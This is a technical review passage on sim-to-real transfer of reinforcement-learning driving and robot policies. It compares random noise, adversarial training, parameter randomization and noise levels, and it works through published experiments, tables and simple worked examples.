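The stronger control, with a gain of 1, helps if the real disturbance persists. In a steady crosswind that moves the car 0.5 metres per step, it leaves the car 0.5 metres off its line, compared with 0.81 metres for the gain of 0.618. But if the real car responds to steering three times as strongly as the simulated one, a gain of 1 doubles the error at every step. Training against an adversary that can only push the car sideways doesn't prepare the policy for this difference in steering response.

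In the experiments of Pinto and colleagues, simulated walking and running robots trained against an adversary coped better with changed mass and friction than robots trained without disturbances. The comparison used 50 random seeds per task. Performance without disturbances improved on two tasks and was about the same on the others. The study didn't include training with random forces, so the gains may come partly from having disturbances at all. A common argument for using an adversary is that it finds difficult cases sooner. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on small drones, notes that training against random disturbances often takes large amounts of data.

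### Action-robust decision processes

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, restrict the adversary to the vehicle's commands. In their probabilistic version, the policy π controls the vehicle most of the time, but at each step the adversary π̄ takes over with probability α:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) · π(a | s) + α · π̄(a | s).

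The robust policy maximizes the expected return under the worst possible adversary policy π̄. Replacing π̄ with a fixed random distribution gives ordinary command noise. Sticky actions in Atari games are similar to this. With probability α = 0.25, the agent's previous command, rather than an adversary's, replaces its current one.

The two objectives can lead to different decisions even when the disturbances are equally frequent and have the same maximum size. In the road-edge example, a policy loses 1 point per metre of margin and 100 points for crossing the edge. Suppose a shove of up to 1 metre hits the car on 1.5% of passes. A random shove is equally likely to be any size up to that limit and to go in either direction, while an adversarial shove always moves the car 1 metre towards the edge.

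| Margin | Expected cost, random shoves | Expected cost, adversarial shoves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 m | 1 | 1 |

Training with random shoves favours leaving no margin, whereas training against the adversary favours leaving a full metre. If the real shoves are random, the policy that leaves a metre incurs a penalty a third higher than necessary.

Tessler and colleagues also define a noisy version, in which the adversary is always present but weak:

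applied command = (1 − α) · a + α · ā,

where a is the policy's command and ā is the adversary's. With α = 0.1, a policy that asks for 3 m/s² while the adversary brakes at 3 m/s² gets 2.4. They compare the probabilistic version to sudden pushes and the noisy version to a wrong mass.

The probabilistic version has stronger theoretical guarantees. It always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, whereas the best policy in the noisy version may have to choose commands at random so that the adversary can't anticipate them. Tessler and colleagues also prove that their algorithm for the probabilistic version converges to the optimal value when the calculations are exact. This version is equivalent to planning for the worst model in a particular set, whose size depends only on α. A designer therefore doesn't have to list uncertain masses and friction coefficients, but gets protection only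 against errors that resemble a wrong command.

The proofs don't cover neural networks. In simulated robot tasks, both versions usually outperformed a standard learner when masses changed, and often did so without any disturbance. The probabilistic version did worse than the standard learner at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong. Training the adversary more relative to the policy also lowered performance, although in theory the order of optimization shouldn't matter in the probabilistic version.

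### Random and adversarial commands in a racing simulator

*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) compared random and adversarial disturbances in the racing simulator TORCS. After every ten commands from the policy, the car executed one command chosen either at random or by a trained adversary. The disturbances began only after 550,000 training steps, because the policy never earned any reward when an adversary was present from the start.

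Some policies were also risk-averse. They keep ten estimates of each command's value and subtract a penalty when the estimates differ. The scores below count only crashes and getting stuck, each of which loses 2.5 points, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Training | Clean test | Random test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
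| Adversarial | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Random, risk-averse | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversarial, risk-averse | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Without risk aversion, the randomly trained policy scored better in the test without disturbances, but the adversarially trained policy scored better under both random and adversarial disturbances. A single random command rarely causes a crash on this track, because the car hits the wall only after a series of pushes in the same direction. Random training therefore included few of the situations that lead to crashes. Risk aversion helped the randomly trained policy against random disturbances but hardly at all against the adversary.

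Pan and colleagues describe the figures as averages of the best results, which probably overstates every policy's performance, and they don't report the spread. All the tests used the same simulated car, so they measure resistance to perturbations, not transfer to different physics.

### The second roundabout experiment

Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, added adversarial training to the Delaware experiments. They trained seven policies, one without added noise, three with Gaussian noise and three with an adversary's perturbations. In each group of three, one policy was trained with perturbed observations, one with perturbed commands and one with both. Unlike Jang and colleagues, they varied the traffic during training, with two to five vehicles arriving from the north and two to eight from the west. In the physical tests, they chose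 the group sizes at random and shifted the western group's starting point by up to half a metre, which changed its arrival time by up to 1.67 seconds.

These are the results in the paper's 2019 version:

| Training | Signals perturbed | Average time | Average speed | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no learned policy) | – | 25.7 s | 0.29 m/s | 71 |
| Adversarial | Both | 25.0 s | 0.25 m/s | 33 |
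| Adversarial | Commands | 29.3 s | 0.30 m/s | 16 |
| Adversarial | Observations | 28.8 s | 0.31 m/s | 8 |
| Gaussian | Both | 30.3 s | 0.21 m/s | 7 |
| Gaussian | Observations | 31.9 s | 0.30 m/s | 7 |
| Gaussian | Commands | 39.3 s | 0.27 m/s | 8 |
| No added noise | – | 34.7 s | 0.29 m/s | 10 |

Only the policy trained against an adversary that perturbed both signals was faster than the baseline, by just 0.7 seconds. Every policy trained with Gaussian noise was slower than the baseline. The one trained with noise in both signals, which had succeeded in the earlier study, took 18% longer. The policy trained with Gaussian noise in the commands alone was the slowest of all, behind the one trained without added noise.

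In the first experiment, the policy trained without noise sometimes slowed the western group far too much. In the second, Chalaki and colleagues report extreme metering from the policies trained with Gaussian noise. Since this fault appeared both with and without noise in training, it would be unwise to conclude from either study that noise or its absence causes it.

The outcome may have differed because the varied traffic in the second experiment already prevented the policies from specializing in one pattern of arrivals, so noise could help less. The command noise was also stronger, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², five times the earlier value and half of the largest acceleration the policy could request.

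The size of the perturbations also complicates the comparison between Gaussian and adversarial training. Chalaki and colleagues limited the adversary to 0.1 m/s² in the commands, while the Gaussian noise was typically five times as large. For observations, the adversary's limit was 0.2 on the normalized scale, and the Gaussian standard deviation was 0.1. Smaller adversarial perturbations to the commands can have a similar cumulative effect because the adversary can keep pushing in one direction. If acceleration limits are ignored, the Gaussian command noise changes a vehicle's speed by about 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.2 m/s over 20 seconds, and the adversary can change it by 0.1 × 20 = 2 m/s. At any given moment, however, the Gaussian noise interferes much more with the policy's commands.

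The two groups of policies also used different learning algorithms, trust region policy optimization for the Gaussian ones and proximal policy optimization for the adversarial ones. Most of the averages come from seven to sixteen trials, so a few large groups of cars could raise the average time considerably. Many of the baseline trials used whichever cars were left over from a previous test, so their group sizes may have differed from those in the other conditions. The best adversarial policy was at least 5 seconds faster on average than the Gaussian ones. That difference is large enough to take seriously, but it can't be attributed to the adversary alone. The same policy's 0.7-second advantage over the baseline could be due to chance differences in group size.

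### Overcautious and unstable training

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had much less success with the standard method. They trained policies to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road, simulating the vehicle with a bicycle model. The adversary could alter the acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values (0.6 m/s² and 4 degrees). They tested the policies on two altered versions of the simulated vehicle. One limited how fast the steering could turn, a limit they had observed on a real test vehicle, and the other changed the distances to the axles. Both tests also included random disturbances.

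Most of the adversarially trained policies were worse than the ordinary policy in both safety and efficiency. Ma and colleagues identify three ways in which the training failed:

- The policy became too conservative and performed poorly.
- It failed so badly early in training that it never recovered.
- The adversary nearly always used its maximum strength, so the policy adapted to that one pattern and coped badly with others.

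The adversarial training was changed in two ways. The adversary received a bonus whenever it stayed below its maximum strength, which encouraged it to look for the smallest disturbance that would still cause trouble. Each learner also trained against an average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version, a method called neural fictitious self-play. With both changes, the policy was safer than the ordinary one on the altered vehicles and earned only slightly less reward. Neither change alone made it safer than the ordinary policy.

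Ma and colleagues matched the training times, but judging by the batch sizes, the policies trained by the standard adversarial method saw only about half as much driving as the ordinary policy, which gave the ordinary policy an advantage. They also didn't train a policy with random disturbances alone, so the study can't show whether those would have been enough.

Later work reports similar trouble. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the policy, and the resulting disturbances are too aggressive for stable training. Its remedy is to judge the adversary by a ratio:

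accumulated cost / accumulated squared size of the disturbances.

In the LQR example, doubling the push quadruples both quantities, so the adversary gains nothing just by pushing harder. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which studies attacks on a car's sensors, criticizes adversaries that try to change the policy's command as much as possible at each step, because they ignore how a dangerous situation develops over several seconds. Its training method therefore gives the two learners rewards that aren't exact opposites and adds constraints.

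Better optimization doesn't solve the problem of choosing the adversary's limits. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that worst-case methods assume a designer has specified exactly the right set of perturbations. If an adversary may turn any road to ice, the policy that does best in the worst case may drive very slowly even on dry asphalt. Unrealistic extremes have little influence in training with random noise if they are rare, but worst-case training doesn't take their probability into account.

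### Worst-case training without a second learner

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, keep the worst-case objective but remove the adversary as a separate learner. Their method trains an additional value estimate, Q_adv, which predicts the return if the worst small perturbation δ occurs at every future step. Its target is

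r + γ · min Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ), over all δ no larger than ε,

which is the SARSA target with the worst δ added to the policy's next command. A short gradient search finds that δ. The policy then maximizes a weighted mixture of the ordinary estimate and Q_adv, with roughly equal weights. When improving one would worsen the other, the method removes the conflicting part of each update.

During training the policy carries out its own commands, with only the usual exploration noise, so an adversary can't ruin its experience. The mixture also keeps clean performance in the objective. Nie and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with at least ten random seeds per condition. These are average returns on two of the four tasks for which they compare all the methods below:

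| Task and training | Clean test | Random perturbations | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, ordinary | 5,548 | 5,447 | 719 |
| Ant, random noise | 5,330 | 4,766 | 2,130 |
| Ant, trained adversary | 705 | 439 | 56 |
| Ant, new method | 6,228 | 5,793 | 2,853 |
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,155 | 2,145 | 621 |
| Hopper, random noise | 2,887 | 2,814 | 778 |
| Hopper, trained adversary | 2,865 | 2,830 | 806 |
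| Hopper, new method | 3,618 | 3,433 | 914 |

The trained-adversary results use the method of Tessler and colleagues, taking whichever of its two versions did better in each test. This method worked on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but failed almost completely on the four-legged Ant, even without perturbations. The new method had the highest average in every test on all four tasks. These results suggest that much of the difficulty of adversarial training comes from training two learners against each other, and that a policy trained for good worst-case performance can still perform well without perturbations.

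Under random perturbations, the policy trained with noise did worse than the ordinary policy on Ant, much like the noise-trained agents in the Indoor-Training Effect study, but clearly better on Hopper.

Nie and colleagues perturbed only the commands and tested in the simulators used for training, without changing mass, friction or delay. It is unknown whether their method would have avoided the collisions on the Delaware roundabout.

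## Randomizing vehicle parameters and adapting to them

Per-step noise and adversaries disturb a car whose mass, brakes and tyres stay the same throughout training. Parameter randomization gives the policy a different car in every episode. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a set of physical constants θ, such as mass, brake strength and steering delay, from ranges that the designer has chosen.
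2. Run an episode with this vehicle, keep θ fixed until the end, and record the return.
3. After doing this with many vehicles, adjust the policy to raise the average return.

The objective is the same kind of average as in the linear examples, but with a general policy in place of the gain. The simulated vehicles usually run in parallel. For example, Cha and colleagues simulated 4,096 humanoid robots at once.

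Each vehicle behaves consistently for a whole episode, so its response to the last command is evidence of how it will respond to the next. A policy with memory can use this evidence to adjust its driving, while one without memory needs a compromise that works acceptably for every vehicle in the range.

### Two braking strengths

Suppose simulated cars approach a stop line at various speeds. Full braking slows half of them at 8 m/s² and the other half at 4 m/s². The policy observes the car's speed and its distance from the line, but not the strength of its brakes, and the penalty for crossing the line is so large that the car must never cross it.

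From 20 m/s, a car with strong brakes stops in 25 metres and a car with weak brakes in 50. A policy without memory has to start braking 50 metres before the stopping point in case the brakes are weak. If they are strong, the car is soon going slower than it needs to, but the policy cannot distinguish it from a weak-braked car that approached more slowly and could have the same speed at the same distance. The policy therefore eases off and brakes again whenever a weak-braked car would need to, and both cars take 5 seconds to cover the last 50 metres.

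A policy with memory can brake for 0.2 seconds at the 50-metre mark and compare its speed before and after. If it has lost only 0.8 m/s, the brakes are weak and it keeps braking, so the test wastes no time. If it has lost 1.6 m/s, the brakes are strong, so it coasts at 18.4 m/s and brakes again about 21 metres before the line.

| Policy | Time with strong brakes | Time with weak brakes |
|---|---|---|
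| No memory | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Memory | 3.9 s | 5.0 s |
| Knows the brake strength in advance | 3.75 s | 5.0 s |

If the reward favours short travel times, testing the brakes raises the average return, so a policy can learn to do it during training without being programmed to.

Now suppose the simulator redraws the brake strength every 0.1 seconds. The strength at one step then doesn't help predict the strength at the next, so the policy gains nothing by remembering it. The brakes average 6 m/s², so the policy can plan to stop in about 33 metres and add a few metres for random variation. That plan would leave it unprepared for a car whose brakes are always weak.

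Engineers usually give a policy memory by using a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next. They can also give an ordinary network its last few observations and commands as extra inputs.

### Latent Markov decision processes

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, turn this idea into a theory. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal name for an environment with states, actions, rewards and a rule for the next state. In a latent MDP, chance selects one MDP from a set at the start of each episode, and the policy has to act without knowing which. The theory limits the policy's shortfall on the real system. It rests on three main assumptions:

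- The real system is one of the simulators in the set.
- Training finds the policy with the best average return when every simulator is equally likely, and that policy may use the whole history of the episode.
- From any state, some way of acting reaches any other state within D steps on average.

The last assumption suits a robot arm, which can always move back to where it was. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the episode, which is the worst possible rate. Driving violates the assumption whenever a mistake is irreversible. For example, if a car hits a barrier before its policy has detected that the brakes are weak, it is too late for the policy to adapt.

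They analyse three settings. In the table, H is the number of steps in an episode, M the number of simulators and S the number of states. The bounds leave out constant factors.

| Set of simulators | Upper bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Finite, all clearly different | D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| Finite, some possibly almost identical | D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)) |
| Infinite | D · √(d · H · log(H · N)) / ν + L · ε |

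"Clearly different" means that any two simulators have at least one state and action after which their next-state probabilities differ by a total of δ or more. The brake test is one such action. In the infinite case, d and N measure how complicated the set is, and ν is the probability of drawing a simulator within a distance ε of the real system. L limits how quickly the policy's return changes with that distance.

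A policy can lose at most 1 point per step, so the worst possible shortfall over an episode of H steps is H. Because the bound grows with √H, making episodes four times longer roughly doubles the total loss and roughly halves the loss per step. When the simulators are clearly different, the total loss hardly grows with episode length.

The braking example shows why this requires memory. Suppose a car with strong brakes has to stop at 100 lines in one episode. A policy without memory loses 1.25 seconds at every line, or 125 seconds in total, while a policy with memory loses about 0.1 seconds at the first line and nothing afterwards, because it has learned how strong the brakes are. Chen and colleagues point out that without memory, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to episode length.

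Their proof compares the trained policy with a simpler one, so it doesn't require knowing how the trained policy behaves. For clearly different simulators, they construct a policy that tries the most revealing actions, rules out the simulators that don't fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. If this policy's shortfall is at most C on every simulator, then the policy with the best average return has an average shortfall of at most C. The latter policy's shortfalls on all M simulators therefore add up to at most M · C, and since none can be negative, no single one exceeds M · C.

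When some simulators are almost identical, a policy may never identify which one it is in. In that case, Chen and colleagues replace the simple policy with an algorithm that keeps exploring while it acts. They also prove that any policy has a shortfall of at least order √(DMH) on some set of M simulators, so no method can improve on √H in general.

The bounds describe a trend but are far too loose to certify a particular car. With ten simulators that may be almost identical, a D of only 10 steps, and the missing constant set to 1, the bound falls below the worst possible shortfall only after about 1.7 million steps, or 46 hours of driving at ten steps per second.

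The infinite case is the most relevant to driving, because mass and friction vary continuously. The bound divides by ν, so it is larger when few of the simulated vehicles resemble the real one. If a designer doubles the ranges of four independent parameters, the share of vehicles close to the real one falls to a sixteenth of what it was, and the first term of the bound grows at least 16-fold. The real loss needn't grow nearly as much, but the formula does show a drawback of wide ranges even for a policy with perfect memory.

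### Ranges fitted to recorded data

Designers can also choose the ranges with the help of recordings from the real vehicle. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that describes the uncertain constants by a normal distribution with mean μ and spread Σ. It chooses μ and Σ to maximize

Σ log E_θ[ P_θ(s′ | s, a) ],

where the sum covers all recorded transitions from a state s and command a to the next state s′. E_θ is the average over the normal distribution, and P_θ is the probability that a simulator with constants θ gives to that transition. The policy then trains on vehicles from the fitted distribution.

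They prove that with more data, the mean approaches the true constants and the spread shrinks to zero, which in effect ends the randomization. This is appropriate for the car that produced the recordings, but if that car later carries four passengers, a very narrow range may exclude its new constants.

The result holds only if the constants can be identified from the recordings. Recordings of gentle driving contain little information about how a car behaves at the limit of its grip. With such data, the method converges only to a set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well. The proofs also require each simulator to spread its prediction over a range of next states. The kinematic bicycle model predicts a single next state, so the theory would apply to it only if noise were added at each step.

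Fickinger and colleagues prove that the distribution converges, but not that the resulting policy transfers better than one trained on uniform ranges. An argument by Chen and colleagues suggests how it could. With M equally likely simulators, the one that matches the real vehicle has a weight of 1/M, which gives their bound a factor of M. Fickinger and colleagues show that with enough data, their distribution places more than half its weight close to the true constants, which would reduce the factor to about 2.

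If no setting of the simulator matches the real system, the guarantee becomes very weak. The bound grows by 4H² times the largest difference between the real and the fitted transition probabilities. In an episode of H = 600 steps, that increase alone exceeds the worst possible shortfall unless the difference is below 1 in 2,400.

### Random forces on a robot arm

Theory favours randomized parameters with memory, but an early comparison on hardware came out differently. In 2020, Valassakis and colleagues trained policies for a robot arm with randomized parameters or with random forces. They tested each version with and without a recurrent network. In one task the arm had to reach a point above a table, and in another it had to push a block to a target. These are the success rates on the real arm, each from 21 trials:

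| Training | Reaching, no memory | Reaching, memory | Pushing, no memory | Pushing, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 0% | 19% | 10% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| Random forces | 86% | 10% | 81% | 38% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 71% | 29% | 38% | 14% |

For policies without memory, both kinds of randomization clearly helped in reaching. The two differed by five trials, which could be due to chance. The difference in pushing is too large to be due to chance, but the policy trained with random parameters succeeded in only 55% of its simulated trials, so it had not fully learned the task before it was tested on the real arm. In a third task, sliding an object across a tilting plate, only the memoryless policy trained with random forces succeeded, in one trial out of seven.

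Valassakis and colleagues allowed at most two adjustments of the ranges after training, because they wanted to know what works without much effort on each task. Even so, setting up the random parameters took several days, compared with a few hours for the forces. They had also fitted the simulated arm to the real one before applying either method, which may have left only small errors for the noise to cover.

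Memory made the reaching policies much worse on the real arm. All of them succeeded in at least 99% of simulated trials, so they had learned the task but failed to transfer. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of 6 to 8 seconds were too short for the policy to learn much about the arm, or that the recurrent networks needed more tuning. The networks may also have come to rely on patterns in the simulated arm's responses that only a policy with memory can pick up and that the real arm didn't reproduce.

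They also tested a method that explicitly estimates the simulator's constants from recent motion and passes them to the policy. Its estimates were off by 11% to 13% of each constant's range on average, and the policy never succeeded at reaching or pushing, even in simulation. Estimating the constants is difficult partly because different constants can produce the same motion. For example, a heavy car with strong brakes can slow down exactly like a light car with weak ones. This ambiguity is harmless when the task is stopping at a line, because only the deceleration matters.

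### Torque perturbations on humanoid robots

The experiments of Cha and colleagues bring this comparison up to date. They trained a humanoid robot 180 centimetres tall to walk, using three methods:

- random parameters, with masses and friction varying by up to 40%
- random forces, based on the method of Campanaro and colleagues, together with a motor strength that varied by up to 20%
- their own disturbing torques, which come from a small neural network with random weights

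The results in simulation were as follows:

| Test | Random parameters | Random forces | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within the parameter ranges used for training | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Success with ranges 10% wider | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| Speed with springy joints (command: 0.8 m/s) | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Still walking after 60 s on soft, rough ground with altered feet | 0 of 3 policies | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

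Policies trained with random forces did better than those trained with random parameters when the test included effects that no parameter setting could imitate, and worse when only the parameters varied. Policies trained with the random network did best in every test. On the real robot, all three methods followed commands about equally well on a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy trained with random parameters fell, some trained with random forces fell or veered off course, and all those trained with the random network crossed it.

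The first row of the table is surprising because that test used the same conditions in which the parameter-trained policies had practised. Random parameters probably made learning harder, as noise did in the Indoor-Training Effect study. The random network disturbed only half of the simulated robots, so policies trained with it could learn to walk using the undisturbed half. Some of the random network's advantage may therefore come from easier training rather than from a better imitation of reality.

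All the humanoid policies had memory. A recurrent network condensed the robot's recent history into 24 numbers and was trained to encode hidden quantities, such as the disturbing torques, in them. The good results show that policies with memory can transfer to hardware, despite the failures on the robot arm. They don't show how much the memory contributed, because Cha and colleagues didn't compare these policies with one that had no memory.

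### Self-play driving systems

In self-play, copies of one policy drive the cars in a simulation, so the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. Current systems combine self-play with parameter randomization on a very large scale. Gigaflow, an influential 2025 example, trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. According to *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), Gigaflow used variants of a single synthetic road network and the same bicycle model for every type of road user.

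TerraZero uses real road layouts and separate models for cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Like *TerraTransfer*, it gives every vehicle new throttle, steering, acceleration and speed coefficients in each episode. This also exposes the policy to more varied traffic, because copies of the policy behave less alike when their vehicles differ. The policy network has no memory, but it doesn't need any to identify its vehicle because the simulator includes the four coefficients in its observations.

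*TerraTransfer* trains its driving policy in the same simulator for 96 hours on 16 graphics processors, covering 2.4 billion kilometres. The response coefficients range from 0.5 to 1.5, so one car may respond three times as strongly as another to the same throttle command. The simulator also varies the car's length between 3.5 and 5.5 metres and its width between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, and gives the policy all these values. A second stage replaces the simulator's description of the road and the other vehicles with features computed from camera images. In HUGSIM, a simulator built from real street scenes, the camera-based policy scored 0.490, close to the original policy's 0.520 and above the best earlier system's 0.452.

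Showing the policy the vehicle's coefficients changes what it learns from randomization. If the coefficients are hidden and the policy has no memory, it has to drive carefully enough for every vehicle in the range. If it receives them as input, it can learn the best way to drive each vehicle, and training doesn't reward it for keeping a margin for the others. In the braking example, a policy that is told the brakes are strong starts braking 25 metres before the line. If that information is wrong and the brakes are weak, the car crosses the line at 14 m/s.

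On a real car, the policy therefore needs a source of accurate coefficients. Engineers could measure how strongly the car responds and enter the result, but a fixed value goes out of date when the load or the road surface changes. The car's software could instead estimate the coefficients continuously from recent driving. With the 12% error typical of the robot arm experiments, an estimate might be 1.12 on TerraTransfer's scale when the true value is 1. If that coefficient scaled the brakes, a car that needs 25 metres to stop would start braking 2.7 metres too late. Cha and colleagues avoid a separate estimator by training the policy's own memory to extract the hidden values.

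TerraTransfer still has this requirement when it uses cameras, because they replace only the inputs about the road and other vehicles. The part of the network that reads the car's own state and coefficients is unchanged. Wu and colleagues set the coefficients to suit each benchmark and ran all the tests in simulation, so the results don't show what happens when the values are wrong on a real car.

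The published scores also don't show how much the randomized dynamics contributed. TerraZero scored 94.19 on val14, a simulated test of common urban driving situations, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow. Both systems randomize vehicle dynamics, but they differ in their maps, traffic and training methods. Wu and colleagues randomized the dynamics, rewards and traffic density throughout training for the policy that scored 94.19. *TerraTransfer* reports experiments that change one component of the camera stage at a time, but all of them start from the same randomized driving policy.

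To isolate the effect, a team would have to train a second policy with all four coefficients fixed at 1, keep everything else the same, and test both policies on altered vehicles. It would also have to vary the accuracy of the coefficients shown to the randomized policy. For TerraTransfer, this would take at least another 96 hours on 16 processors, which the company can afford because it has already done one such run.

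## How much noise to use and what it costs in clean conditions

In most of the experiments covered so far, the researchers chose a single noise level before training, and that choice can decide the outcome. The second roundabout experiment in Delaware used command noise five times as strong as the first, which may partly explain why noise helped in one and not in the other.

Researchers usually describe the same effects of increasing noise. A little noise improves performance when the real vehicle differs from the simulated one and barely reduces it when the two match. More noise makes the policy cautious. For example, doubling the noise nearly doubled the best margin from the road edge. With too much noise, the learner never finds a good policy, and performance is poor whether or not the vehicles match.

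A car may drive slowly on the road because its policy is cautious or because the policy failed to learn, and the two problems have different remedies. A cautious policy scores well in the noisy simulator where it was trained, so more training won't make it less cautious. The designer has to narrow the noise or give the policy memory. A policy that failed to learn scores badly even in that simulator, and training it longer or starting with easier conditions may help.

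### Three noise levels on a small robot

*Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) reports an early test of how much noise to use. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey developed controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors, using artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. A computer scored neural networks on how well they drove a simulated robot, then bred new networks from the better ones with random changes.

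The simulator was fitted to measurements of the real robot, including the random variation in its sensors and motors. Evolution then ran with no noise, with Gaussian noise of the measured standard deviation, or with twice that standard deviation. At each noise level, there were five runs for each of two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp.

The researchers gave each finished network two marks out of ten. One was for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and the other for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulated behaviour. These are the averages:

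| Noise in simulation | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured noise level did best in every column, and doubling it was about as bad as leaving noise out. For example, one network evolved without noise circled the simulated room forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this route. It then hit obstacles because the network ignored the sensors on one side.

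The other failure came from a network that evolved with double noise and came to depend on it. The network used one light sensor on each side to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received too little light to register. In the simulator, noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold, so the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, and the real robot jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the wall behind it. A car could learn a similar dependence if noise in training regularly got it moving from a standstill.

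The noise level also affected how well evolution worked. Each score came from only two 20-second trials. Without noise, using so few trials favoured networks that did very well from some starting positions and very badly from others. With double noise, the same network could get very different scores in two identical evaluations, so selection depended more on luck. More trials per score would have reduced the luck but slowed evolution, which suggests that the amount of noise a learner can tolerate depends partly on the available computing time.

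The scores are subjective, and there were only five runs per condition. One obstacle avoider evolved with double noise scored 8 for both quality and match, the same as the highest-quality one evolved with measured noise. The match score is also closer to a measure of the drop from simulated to real returns than to a measure of real performance. For example, one lamp-seeking network scored 10 for match but only 5 for quality, because it was equally mediocre in simulation and reality.

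### Hiding the unreliable parts of a simulator

The network that depended on noise could do so because the extra noise was equally strong in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, therefore proposed varying the simulator between trials, including the noise level. Engineers now call a similar method parameter randomization.

The method divides a simulator into a "base set" and "implementation aspects". The base set contains the interactions that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. The designer models these reasonably well and varies them slightly from trial to trial, by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong. Implementation aspects are everything else, by-products of the program with no counterpart in reality. The designer varies these so widely that any controller relying on them will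 fail in some trials.

Suppose the designer knows only that a sensor returns some value between 0 and 13 in a certain direction. If the simulator always returns 7, or always draws evenly from the whole range, controllers can exploit a false regularity. Jakobi avoids this by changing the rule for producing the values in each trial, so that controllers can rely only on the range.

This allowed very crude simulators. In one experiment, a Khepera robot had to detect which side of a corridor a light was on, remember it, and turn to that side at a junction. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and two tables containing 152 numbers in total. Jakobi reports that controllers that succeeded reliably in simulation were also very robust on the real robot.

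The method has two limits. If covering the simulator's errors requires too much variation, evolution won't produce a reliable controller. If the designer makes too many features unreliable, the remaining ones may not be enough to do the task.

In driving, the idea would suit a tyre model that is accurate in normal cornering but unreliable once the car slides. The designer could vary grip slightly in normal cornering and drastically during a slide. The policy could then never rely on recovering from a slide, so it would learn to avoid sliding. It would be somewhat slower, and the method would be useless for a car that is supposed to drift.

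### Lap time and grip in F1TENTH racing

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, fitted their simulator to 36 minutes of recorded driving, then varied the width of randomization for a 1:8-scale autonomous race car. The car raced on an L-shaped track 17 metres long and 1 metre wide.

At the start of each training episode, the simulator multiplied parameters by random factors with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, where σ was 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. One group of policies trained with only tyre friction randomised, because temperature and dust change a track's grip. Another trained with all the vehicle model's parameters randomised, including mass, inertia and weight distribution.

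Each policy then drove 20 laps. The researchers recorded lap times and an off-track error, which adds up how far the car was beyond the track's edge and for how long:

E_off = (1 / N) · ∫ e_off(t) dt.

Here N is the number of laps and e_off is the car's distance beyond the track edge, or zero when the car is on the track. A car that is 2 centimetres over the edge for 0.1 seconds adds 0.002 metre-seconds.

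As friction randomization widened, laps tended to get slower and the off-track error smaller, which is the expected trade-off between speed and safety. Czechmanowski and colleagues judged σ = 0.02 an acceptable compromise and used it for the rest of their experiments.

A rough calculation shows why such a small number makes sense in racing. The highest speed v at which a car can take a bend of radius r satisfies v² = μ · g · r, so cornering speed is proportional to the square root of the friction μ. Their policy had no memory and could not work out how much grip it had in the current episode. Suppose such a policy drives slowly enough for friction two standard deviations below normal, which covers about 98% of episodes. If grip limited its speed all the way round, the cost on a 5.8-second lap would be as follows:

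| σ | Friction allowed for | Cornering speed | Time added per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% of normal | 98.0% | 0.12 s |
| 0.05 | 90% of normal | 94.9% | 0.31 s |
| 0.10 | 80% of normal | 89.4% | 0.68 s |

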